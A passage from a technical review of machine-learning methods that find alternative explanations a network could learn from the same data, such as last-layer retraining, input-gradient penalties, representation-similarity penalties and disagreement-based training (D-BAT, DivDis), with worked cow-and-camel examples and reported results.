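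To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied for reasons other than the difference a − b. The measure was 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network. Networks with constant attention tended to use the pizza method, and those with ordinary attention tended to use the clock method. When the researchers varied the strength of attention, some networks fell between the two, possibly because some of their circles used the clock method and others the pizza method.

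McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the approximate version, each hidden unit responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and the overlap of several groups singles out the correct answer.

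Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. In a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, they found that the inputs to the hidden units formed the pizza's disc of midpoints, not the clock's circle. Across hundreds of networks, this kind of analysis could barely distinguish those with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still presents the clock and pizza as separate algorithms, though it cites the earlier attempt to unify them.

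The shared disc is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin the calculation in the same way. Their output scores still differ measurably, so whether they count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. This hardly matters to someone who wants a model that behaves differently, because both kinds of network give the correct sum for every pair. Memorising and adding, by contrast, give different answers to new pairs.

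### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's last layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden features below it. If those features encode both shape and background but the last layer relies on background, replacing only that layer can change the network's explanation.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method that does this in two stages. First, train the whole network normally. Then freeze everything except the last layer, discard that layer, and train a new one on a small set of examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. They tested it on four data sets:

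- Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of training images.
- CelebA asks for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and only 1% of the training images show blond men.
- In MNLI, the sentence pairs used in the BERT experiments, words such as "never" are more common in contradictions.
- CivilComments asks whether a comment is toxic, which is correlated with mentions of groups such as Muslims or women.

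Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the network handles worst, such as water birds on land.

| Data set | Worst group, original | Worst group, new last layer | Average, original | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
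| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The balanced examples alone could not have taught the network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

This method also shows that ordinary networks can have two explanations in one basin. With the earlier layers frozen, the usual classification loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so along a straight line between the old and new weights, it never exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. If the new last layer still fits the original training data well, no loss barrier separates the two networks.

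*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports similar evidence. Ensembles restricted to one basin did worse than ordinary ensembles, but distillation, which trains networks to imitate the outputs of others, recovered much of the missing performance without leaving the basin. However, distillation required networks from other basins to imitate, so it cannot be used to discover an unknown explanation.

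### Where the unused feature comes from

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on Waterbirds with every mismatched image removed, so that background predicted the label perfectly. Retraining the last layer on balanced images raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. The earlier layers therefore already contained information that could be used to recognise the bird, even though the networks didn't need it to fit the training data.

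Most of that ability probably came from pretraining. All of these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, whose classes include many kinds of bird. An ImageNet network never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer, while one trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 53.9%. Waterbirds has 4,800 training images, however, and on the much larger CelebA, a network without pretraining reached 85.0%.

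To test networks without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues adapted the digit-and-vehicle images of Shah and colleagues, which have a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and an object that is harder to classify below. The networks again relied entirely on the digit when the digit predicted the label perfectly. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the lower object from the networks' hidden features.

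A successful probe does not prove that the network learned the feature during training, because features learned for one task can help with another. The control networks were trained on the digits alone and then probed for the lower object, which was absent from their training images. The probe was right 92.5% of the time when the lower object was another digit and 61.4% when it was a car or truck. On networks trained on the full images, the probe's accuracy rose to 99% for a second digit but was no better than the control for cars and trucks, so there is no evidence that these networks had learned to recognise the vehicles. If the digit was wrong in even 1% of training images, the probe was more accurate than in the control for every kind of lower object.

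### What later work has found

Retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the data for it seemed no better balanced than the original training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the gain came mainly from better balance between the groups, and that it disappeared when the new data had the same balance as the old. The experiments did not support the researchers' first explanation, that the new layer benefited from examples the frozen layers had not fitted. Two variants that appear to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples the original network gets wrong. The method therefore still depends on examples in which the competing features predict different labels.

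Retraining only the last layer can leave much of the old explanation in place. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst groups but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit on ImageNet. Given images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, a standard network classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with the original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

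### When another minimum is unnecessary

The check requires labelled examples in which the features disagree, such as cows on sand, because a probe for shape could succeed on the original training photographs by using the background. One can then train the probe on these examples and compare its performance with that of the same probe on a control network for which the feature was not useful during training.

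If the probe clearly beats the control, the next step is to retrain the last layer and test the network on further examples in which the features disagree. If it performs about as well as a network trained on the wanted feature alone, there is no need to search for another minimum. On Waterbirds, for example, retraining the last layer gave 92.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 91.9% for a network trained on balanced data. If the retrained network still follows the old feature, as with texture on ImageNet, the earlier layers probably need to change too.

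If the probe does no better than the control, the network may lack the feature, and reweighting its existing features is unlikely to help. More training on the same data may not add the feature either, because so little error remains. A search for another explanation then has to change what the earlier layers learn, for instance by penalising reliance on the old feature, although a weak penalty may only produce another mixture of rules.

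## Searching by penalising what earlier models relied on

If the first network hasn't learned the wanted rule, researchers can train another on the same data with a penalty for relying on the features the first one used. The old solution still fits every label, but it no longer has the lowest total loss. Repeating this produces a series of models, each trained to differ from all the earlier ones.

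### Find-another-explanation

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a search of this kind and called it find-another-explanation. It measures reliance with the input gradient, so it needs neither shifted data nor a list of the competing features:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Compute its input gradient on every training example and mark the features where the gradient is largest.
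3. Train a new model with a penalty on its gradient at the marked places.
4. Mark the new model's largest gradients and add these marks to the old ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

The marks form a table A with one row per training example and one column per input feature. The entry Aₙ𝑑 is 1 if the search has marked feature *d* of example *n*, and 0 otherwise. Each model minimises

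L = −Σₙ log pₙ(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ𝑑 (Aₙ𝑑 · ∂/∂xₙ𝑑 Σₖ log pₙ(k))² + λ₂ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Here pₙ(k) is the probability the model gives to class *k* for example *n*, and yₙ is the correct class. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when correct labels get a high probability. The second adds up the squared gradients at the marked entries, and is zero in the first round because there are no marks. The third is weight decay, with λ₂ = 0.0001 in the experiments.

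The penalty uses log-probabilities because the gradients of the probabilities themselves become very small when a model is confident. With two classes, let *g* be the gap between the logits and *p* the probability of the first class. The gradient of *p* is p(1 − p) times the gradient of *g*, so at p = 0.999 it is only about a thousandth as large. A model could shrink this gradient just by becoming more confident. The sum of the two log-probabilities has a gradient of (1 − 2p) times the gradient of *g*, which keeps almost its full size at p = 0.999. It is zero at p = 0.5, so the penalty misses examples exactly on the boundary between the classes.

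Ross and colleagues shrink the marked gradients instead of enlarging the others, because a relevant feature can have a small gradient far from the decision boundary and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They mark features separately for each example, since a pixel can matter in one image and be irrelevant in another.

The method marks a feature if its gradient is at least a fraction *c* of the largest gradient. Ross and colleagues often used c = 0.67, which marked 2–5% of all entries. A higher cutoff marks fewer entries, so the next model may still be able to use the old rule through its unmarked features. A lower cutoff may also block features that the next model needs.

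Accuracy on held-out validation data, the normal basis for tuning a setting, is a poor guide to the penalty strength λ₁ because those data usually contain the same misleading feature as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the classification loss and the gradient penalty are about equally large. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy. If λ₁ is far too large, the classification loss becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing. Most of their experiments used λ₁ = 1,000.

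### The search in the cow and camel model

Suppose the first model is the pure shape model, (1, 0). Its input gradient is (1, 0) for every photograph, so the search marks shape and leaves background unmarked. The next model minimises

L = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ₁w₁²

The only setting with zero loss is now (0, 1), the pure background model. In the third round both features have marks. With λ₁ = 100, the loss is

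L = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 100(w₁² + w₂²)

and its minimum has both weights at 1/102. The squared error there is 0.96, almost as bad as using neither feature. Accuracy on the labels would mislead here, because an output of 2/102 for a cow still has the right sign. The two weights are also equal, so the model has no explanation that the earlier ones lacked. The search stops with two explanations, which is the right number.

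The result depends on the first model. Ordinary training from (0, 0) ends at the even mixture, (0.5, 0.5), where both gradients are equally large. The search then marks both features, so the second round fails and it finds neither pure model. From (0.6, 0.4) the search succeeds, because 0.4/0.6 is just under the cutoff of 0.67 and it marks only shape. Find-another-explanation therefore suits tasks where ordinary training settles on one feature. These are also the tasks where new random seeds keep giving the same solution.

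A weak penalty can produce a mixture if the second feature fits the training data less well than the first. Suppose the background matches the animal in only 95% of the training photographs. With λ₁ = 0.19, the best weights after marking shape are 0.5 on shape and 0.45 on background, so the new model still relies on shape for about half of its output. With λ₁ = 100, the weights are about 0.002 and 0.90, so the model relies almost entirely on background.

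### Results on four data sets

Ross and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers throughout. Their first data set, Toy Color, contains 5 × 5 pixel images in four colours, and either of two rules classifies them perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. With ordinary training, the networks learned the corner rule from every random start. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-middle rule may be harder to learn because the three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while the four corners can match in only 4.

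The first penalised round found the top-middle rule. In the next round, λ₁ had to rise from 1,000 to a million before anything changed, and the resulting model had noisy gradients and guessed at random. A penalty that large could ruin any model, so the low accuracy alone doesn't prove that the data contain only two rules. Ross and colleagues put more weight on the explanations having stopped changing.

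They also marked the corners by hand and varied both the penalty strength and the number of marked examples. Over a wide range of settings, the networks used a hybrid of the two rules rather than switching abruptly from one to the other. Getting the networks to switch rules required marking about 1,000 examples, 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included marked examples.

Decoy MNIST adds a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels to a random corner of each handwritten digit image. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images.

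| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits without squares | 98% | 96% |
| Digits with squares, no penalty | 99.6% | 55% |

One round of find-another-explanation brought test accuracy back to the level of the network trained without squares. In later rounds, many gradients followed the strokes of the digits more closely, but by the last round some networks had started to use the squares again, so a later model is not always further from the first one. The squares were still penalised, but by then so were many pixels of the digits, and the easier rule, which used the squares, probably had the lower loss again.

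Iris-Cancer joins four measurements of flowers to 30 measurements from breast cancer records, giving 100 examples in which either part can predict the class. Ordinary networks averaged 92% accuracy on test data, but 81% when the flower measurements were removed. Under find-another-explanation, later models had smaller gradients on the flower measurements and were more accurate on the test data without them, although their training accuracy was lower. Someone who stopped the search at the first drop in training accuracy might have missed the better models.

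On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most influential words changed from round to round. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. These posts had no planted feature, so a change of words is weaker evidence of a new explanation than a change from squares to digits.

### Whether the new models are in other minima

Ross and colleagues describe their method as a way to find models "in shallower local minima that we would normally never explore". Ross (2018) similarly says in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that ordinary optimisation could not have obtained such models. On Toy Color, none of the random restarts reached the top-middle rule, which supports the claim that ordinary training would not normally find these models. The experiments did not test whether the models lie in shallower local minima, because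 they measured the models' accuracy and gradients but not the loss around or between them.

The penalty changes the landscape, and a minimum of the new landscape need not be a minimum of the old one. In the original cow and camel model, (0, 1) has zero loss with or without the penalty and lies on the same valley floor as (1, 0), so it is not a separate minimum. If the background matches the animal in only 95% of photographs, the ordinary loss has a single minimum at (1, 0). The background model is then a minimum only because of the penalty, and further training without the penalty would lead back to the shape model.

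One can therefore test whether a penalised model has reached another minimum by removing the penalty, continuing training and seeing whether the old feature returns. It may well return. When Shah and colleagues pretrained a network on complex features and then gave it a simple one, the network came to rely on the simple one too.

### Training several models with independent gradients

Find-another-explanation trains one model at a time, so an early model can rely on features that later models need but are penalised for using. Ross also described a version that trains the models simultaneously. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) developed this approach for images in *Predicting is not Understanding*, with a penalty on the angle between the models' input gradients.

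They call two models locally independent at an input *x* if their outputs vary independently when small random noise is added to *x*. For very small Gaussian noise, each output changes by the dot product of its gradient with the noise. Two such changes are independent exactly when the gradients are orthogonal. The penalty for models 1 and 2 is therefore

cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

where ∇f is the input gradient. It is 0 for orthogonal gradients and 1 for parallel ones. Training minimises the average prediction loss of all the models plus this penalty, averaged over every pair of models.

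Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages that extend Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images. Each collage has four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number from street photographs, a piece of clothing, and a car or truck. In training, any one tile is enough to determine the label. In each of the four test sets, only one tile is informative. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each group, chosen separately for each test set, so 50% means that no model in the group had learned that tile.

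| Training method | Number of models | House number | Vehicle | Average of all four tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Orthogonal gradients | 8 | 50.4% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| Orthogonal gradients | 1,024 | 58.1% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| Earlier penalty on the gradients' dot product | 128 | 84.9% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Orthogonal gradients, restricted to natural variation | 8 | 85.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
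| The same, then fine-tuned | 8 | 90.9% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| Trained directly on data like the test set | – | 92.4% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

With eight models, the orthogonality penalty alone was nearly useless because the models satisfied it by relying on different single pixels or small groups of pixels, mostly within the digit. Some models began to use the other tiles only when there were far more than 32 models.

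### Gradients that differ while behaviour does not

The cow and camel model shows why so many models can be needed. We can give it a third input, *r*, for a corner pixel that is black in every photograph, so that r = 0. The weights (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) give orthogonal input gradients, because 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the penalty is zero. But both models output *s* for every photograph, so the search has found the shape explanation twice.

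More unused pixels allow more copies. With three unused pixels, four models can all have a weight of 1 on shape and still have gradients orthogonal to one another, if their weights on the pixels are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Teney and colleagues note that the number of models that satisfy the constraint grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. At any one input, there cannot be more exactly orthogonal gradients than dimensions, but a penalty allows small departures from a right angle, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially.

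This problem also affects Ross and colleagues' suggestion that the number of models found roughly measures a data set's redundancy. If each round marks a new 2–5% of the pixels, it takes 20 to 50 rounds to mark them all. The count may then depend on how many groups of pixels can separate the training images, rather than on how many rules a person would recognise.

To exclude the trivial solutions, Teney and colleagues added a penalty on sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images. They assume that natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The penalty is the squared distance between a model's input gradient and its projection onto the manifold. In the corner-pixel example, all natural photographs have r = 0, so the gradient (1, 0, 1) projects to (1, 0, 0) and the penalty is 1. Without the third weight, only two gradients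 can be orthogonal to each other, and the models have to differ in how they use shape and background.

The manifold must come from data in which shape and background vary separately. In the original training photographs they always agree, so all the variation lies along (1, 1). Projecting the shape gradient, (1, 0), onto that direction would give (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty would favour the even mixture over either pure model. Teney and colleagues avoided this by estimating the manifold from training images and unlabelled test images together.

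They estimated that the collages vary in about 24 dimensions. The method worked well with between 4 and 24 models and failed with more, as expected if only 24 orthogonal directions are available. Before fine-tuning, the eight restricted models still scored lower on average than 128 models trained with the earlier penalty, so the main gain at that stage was needing fewer models. Luck can also raise the best score more when the best model is chosen on the test set from 128 or 1,024 models than when it is chosen from eight.

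The fine-tuning step removes both penalties. To keep the models from relying on the digit again, only the model with the largest gradient at a pixel receives that pixel's original value, and the other models receive a random value from another image. So the high final accuracy doesn't show that these solutions are stable under ordinary training on the original collages.

Even without the corner pixel, two models with orthogonal gradients can rely on the same features. If the first model is (0.6, 0.4), the only orthogonal model with zero training loss is (−2, 3). It outputs 1 for a cow in a pasture but −5 for a cow on sand, because it counts the animal's shape as evidence for the wrong class. Similarly, one of Lubana and colleagues' networks learned to predict against the clothing picture. Starting from (0.6, 0.4), Find-another-explanation would have reached the pure background model instead.

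### A test on medical images

Teney and colleagues also applied the method to Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images that a model must classify as tumour or normal. The test images come from different hospitals than the training images. They trained 12 linear classifiers at a time on the fixed features of an already trained network and reported the best one.

| Training method | Accuracy at the test hospitals |
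|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.4% |
| With orthogonal gradients | 74.6% |
| Also restricted to natural variation | 81.6% |
| Also fine-tuned and combined | 82.5% |

Each classifier took the frozen network's last layer of activity as input, so no earlier layer changed. The network must already have computed the features that raised accuracy by 13 points, but its original classifier made little use of them. Like the results of last-layer retraining, this experiment is further evidence that one network can contain several usable explanations.

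Freezing the earlier layers was also a precaution. Teney and colleagues warn against using the independence penalty to train layers that several classifiers share. The shared layers could copy the same feature into several channels, and each classifier could then use a different copy. The classifiers' gradients with respect to those channels would be orthogonal, even though all of them relied on the same part of the image.

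All the figures apply only if someone can pick the best model, and the best model for one group of hospitals was usually not the best for another.

### Penalising similar activity in recurrent networks

The input gradient describes how a model responds to its input but not how it computes the response. Researchers who study the brain often care about the computation and want several candidate mechanisms for one task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) therefore penalises hidden activity similar to that of earlier networks.

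One of their tasks gives a recurrent network two noisy signals and a cue. The network must keep a running total of the signal the cue selects. They trained 40 ordinary networks, ten seeds at each of four sizes of initial weights, and all learned the same solution. Each network stores the total as a position along one of two lines of resting states, one for each cue.

Their method trains a second network on the same task while penalising its similarity to the first, then a third while penalising its similarity to both. Let X be a table of the new network's hidden activity, and Y the same table for an earlier network. The penalty is the share of Y that a linear map can predict from X:

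r²(X → Y) = 1 − min over M of ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

Two networks that solve the task must share the activity that determines the correct output. Qian and Pehlevan remove this shared activity from both tables before computing the penalty, so that the penalty does not interfere with learning the task.

The direction of the prediction matters because a network can look different in a trivial way. It can keep the old solution in a few directions of its activity and fill the rest with large fluctuations that don't affect the output. Qian and Pehlevan show that this can push both CKA and the accuracy of predicting the new activity from the old arbitrarily close to zero.

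The two-unit network that carries (*s*, 10*t*) but reads out only *s* does this, which is why its CKA with a network that carries *s* alone is 0.01. On the balanced set of photographs, predicting (*s*, 10*t*) from *s* also explains only 1/101 of the activity. But predicting *s* from (*s*, 10*t*) is perfect, which shows that the new network still contains the old solution. A penalty on predicting the old activity from the new can fall only if the old activity is no longer linearly available in the new network.

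The penalised networks solved the running-total task with oscillating activity instead of keeping the total in resting states. On a second task, which requires remembering the latest value of each of three on-off signals, they kept the memories without the usual stable states. They sometimes did better than ordinary networks in difficult conditions outside the training range, so some of the differences affected behaviour as well as internal representations.

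Linear prediction can also miss old information that a network stores in a nonlinear form. On the balanced photographs, a layer that carries *st* and *t* cannot linearly predict *s*, but a later layer can recover *s* by multiplying them. The network can then output *s* for every photograph, as the shape model does. Qian and Pehlevan found that their new networks encoded task information more nonlinearly, so tests of behaviour are still necessary.

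A metric that compares how activity changes over time, rather than its layout, can serve the same purpose. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ostrow and colleagues also found alternative solutions in 2026 by penalising similarity to a standard one.

### Penalising similar concepts

Concept bottleneck models for images first score concepts that people can understand, such as "stripes" or "paws", and then choose a class from those scores alone. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ten of them at once with a penalty on the cosine similarity between the models' concept scores.

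The rest of the loss depends on whichever of the ten models is worst at predicting classes and whichever is worst at predicting concepts, so that no model can become different by becoming inaccurate. A model counted as part of the Rashomon set if its class error plus its concept error on validation data was within 0.03 of the same sum for a reference model, which allows about 1.5 percentage points for each.

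Feng and colleagues used SHAP to list the ten most important concepts for each qualifying model, then counted how many different concepts appeared across the lists.

| Data set | Ten random seeds | Similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | 43 | 59 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 36 | 61 |
| Birds (CUB) | 51 | 63 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 36 | 57 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 6 | 6 |

The faces data has only six concepts, so both methods reached the maximum. On the other data sets, the penalised models used more concepts in total, though a method with fewer qualifying models would have a lower count for that reason alone. In one example, one model recognised beavers partly by their small size and chewing teeth, while another relied mainly on the absence of hands.

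The ten models share one frozen network, and each adds its own small set of trainable weights. On the animal data, training took 2.8 GiB of memory, compared with 37.1 GiB for ten separate networks. Most of the reduction came from processing one model at a time during each update, which alone cut memory use to 4.7 GiB.

Concept scores can have low similarity even when two models detect the same concepts. In these models a positive score means that the concept is present, so (10, 1) and (1, 10) both mean that two concepts are present, but their cosine similarity is only 0.2. Two models could produce these scores if they detected both concepts in the same way but were confident about different ones. SHAP also measures only how the final layer uses the concepts, not which part of the image produced them. If a "stripes" score actually depended on the jungle background, it would still look like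 a sensible reason in any of the ten models.

### Image models and language models

In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis tested several ways of making each new model differ from earlier ones. The first method blocks directions in the weights. Any weight matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts, each responding to one input direction, and the largest parts usually matter most. After training a network, Yunis recorded the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix. He then trained the next network on the same data from new initial weights, removing any component along the recorded directions from each update.

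On Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images, the first network relied only on the digit. Swapping the digits for those of the other class made it misclassify almost every image, while swapping the vehicles hardly changed its error. After many rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of the images, so the later networks depended on the vehicles. Their validation error also rose, because vehicles are harder to recognise. Blocking directions in the full weight vector did not work, probably because two long vectors can easily be orthogonal even when the networks use the same features.

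This method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ten image classifiers on small versions of the ImageNet photographs. He measured how many useful features each group had learned by training a linear classifier on the group's combined features to recognise the classes of another data set, CIFAR-100.

| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
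| Ten networks from random seeds | 29.8% |
| Ten networks with blocked weight directions | 30.4% |
| Ten networks with a CKA penalty | 35.7% |

Blocking weight directions gave little or no improvement over random seeds. The networks' activity was also about as similar to one another's as in the random group, so they had probably learned the same features again in a different order. Permutation symmetry makes this easy, because reordering a solution's neurons changes which weight directions it uses.

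CKA ignores the order of the units, so a network can't lower the penalty just by reordering them. For the last row, training penalised the CKA between each new network's middle layers and those of an earlier network chosen at random for each batch. The gain of almost six points shows that the group as a whole had learned more that was useful for the new task, but not that any single network followed a different rule on ImageNet.

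The same penalty did not help in language modelling. Yunis trained groups of six small language models on simple stories and tested their averaged predictions on Simple English Wikipedia. The loss was 7.68 with random seeds alone and 7.69 with the CKA penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Four variants of the penalty that compared the activity in other ways gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72.

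To find out why, Yunis looked at the gradients of the prediction loss with respect to the hidden activity. In the image classifiers, the penalty made both the activity and these gradients less similar between networks. In the language models, it made the activity less similar but left the gradients as similar as before. The language models had changed their internal representations while their predictions stayed much the same. Braun and colleagues had shown that this is always possible in a linear network. Yunis suggests that language models respond this way because predicting text needs most of their capacity, which leaves little room for a truly different solution.

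A penalty on the outputs should avoid this problem, since models with different outputs cannot compute the same function. Yunis tried rewarding each new model for predicting differently from an earlier one, giving more weight to words that the earlier model got wrong, and weighting words by how uncertain the earlier model was. The losses ranged from 7.65 to 7.69, again no clear improvement over random seeds.

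The test may have hidden some differences. A loss of 7.68 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,200, so the models were as uncertain as if they were choosing among 2,200 equally likely words or word pieces. Models that predict the test text this poorly may score alike even if they have learned different things from the stories. Still, the test could detect some improvements, since the random group beat a single model three times as wide.

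Rewarding disagreement on the training text has another drawback. When the earlier model already predicts the right word, a new model can differ only by giving that word a lower probability or by rearranging the probabilities of the wrong words. In the cow and camel example, the shape and background models agree on every training photograph, so rewarding different outputs on those photographs would encourage errors rather than a different explanation.

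## Searching by making models disagree on unlabelled data

The shape and background models agree on every training photograph but disagree on a photograph of a cow on sand. We can use unlabelled photographs like this one to train a second model that fits the training labels but disagrees with the first on those photographs. Penalties on input gradients need no extra data, but a model can satisfy them by using different pixels to apply the same rule. Such a model would still make the same predictions, so it would not count as disagreeing with the first.

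Two groups proposed such methods in early 2022. One method penalises agreement on each image, while the other penalises any statistical dependence between the models' predictions, so the two need different kinds of unlabelled data.

### D-BAT: disagreement on each image

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train their models one at a time and call the method D-BAT. The first model gets ordinary training. The second minimises

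L(h₂) + α A(h₁, h₂)

L is the classification loss on the labelled data, and α sets the strength of the agreement penalty A. For two classes, A is the average over the unlabelled inputs of

−log [ p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for one input. The expression in brackets is the chance of getting two different classes if we draw one from each model's probabilities.

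The penalty rests on a worst-case argument. If at least one model is right on both the training data and the new data, the first model's error on the new data can't exceed its largest disagreement with any model that fits the training labels. Training a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible is a way to look for that worst case.

Suppose the first model relies on background and is certain of every answer. The unlabelled set contains equal numbers of cows in pastures, cows on sand, camels in pastures and camels on sand, so *s* and *t* are independent. On the mismatched photographs (cows on sand and camels in pastures), the penalty is lowest when the second model contradicts the background model, which means predicting the correct animal. On the matched photographs, which look like the training data, the penalty conflicts with the labels. Let *q* be the probability that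 the second model gives to the correct class there. Half of the unlabelled photographs are matched, so their part of the total loss is

−log q − (α/2) log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 2/(2 + α). With α = 0.1, *q* is 0.95, and the second model predicts the same classes as the shape model. With α = 1, *q* falls to 0.67. Above α = 2, *q* is less than one half, so the second model gets every training photograph wrong. It then predicts the opposite of the background model everywhere, so it still classifies by background, but with the classes swapped.

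The conflict disappears if the unlabelled set contains only mismatched photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the second model then relies only on the feature that the first one ignored.

On Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images, ordinary training scored 50.0% on the vehicles. D-BAT's second model reached 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when they paired the digits with frogs, cats and other objects but no cars or trucks. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, D-BAT raised accuracy at the test hospital from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from another. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in different visual styles, a single D-BAT model did not beat an ordinary one by more than the variation between runs.

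The best value of α ranged from one millionth to 1. Pagliardini and colleagues found that smaller values work better when the unlabelled data resemble the training data, as the formula for *q* would suggest. They also acknowledge that if the unlabelled photographs have something in common, such as the look of a different camera, the second model can use the background on training photographs and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. The method fails when telling the two data sets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

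### DivDis: independent predictions

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train all their models at once, as separate last layers, or heads, on one shared network. Their method, DivDis, minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. In the second, I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data:

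I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of predictions *a* and *b*. It is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about the other's. The third term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mix of classes a head predicts on the unlabelled data and an expected mix p(y), usually that of the training labels. It prevents a trivial solution in which a head fits the training data but predicts the same class for every unfamiliar input.

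On the balanced set, the shape and background heads produce each of the four pairs of predictions a quarter of the time. Since 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2, every logarithm is zero and so is I. Two background heads produce only two pairs, each half of the time, which gives I = log 2, or 0.69. A head that fits the training labels can treat the mismatched photographs in four ways:

| Prediction for a cow on sand | Prediction for a camel in a pasture | Mutual information with the background head | Penalty on the mix of classes |
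|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Camel | 0 | 0 |
| Camel | Cow | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cow | Cow | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Camel | Camel | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Only the shape model, in the first row, has no penalty, so here DivDis finds the second explanation without conflict with the labels. DivDis also rejects the reversed background model, because a head that always contradicts another is fully predictable from it, which makes I 0.69 again. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because two models that always disagree can still rely on the same feature.

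If the unlabelled photographs are all mismatched, with every cow on sand and every camel in a pasture, the shape head always predicts the opposite class from the background head and gets the maximum penalty. A head that gives each class a probability of one half here gets no penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore call mutual information the wrong measure of diversity. Each group's criticism of the other's measure is correct for some unlabelled sets.

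DivDis finds different explanations within one basin of the loss landscape. Its heads are linear classifiers on the same features, so, as with last-layer retraining, no loss barrier separates them on the training data, even if one head uses shape and the other uses background.

### Choosing a head, and the results

To choose a head after training, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtain labels for the top few (16 in most experiments) and keep the head that is most accurate on those.

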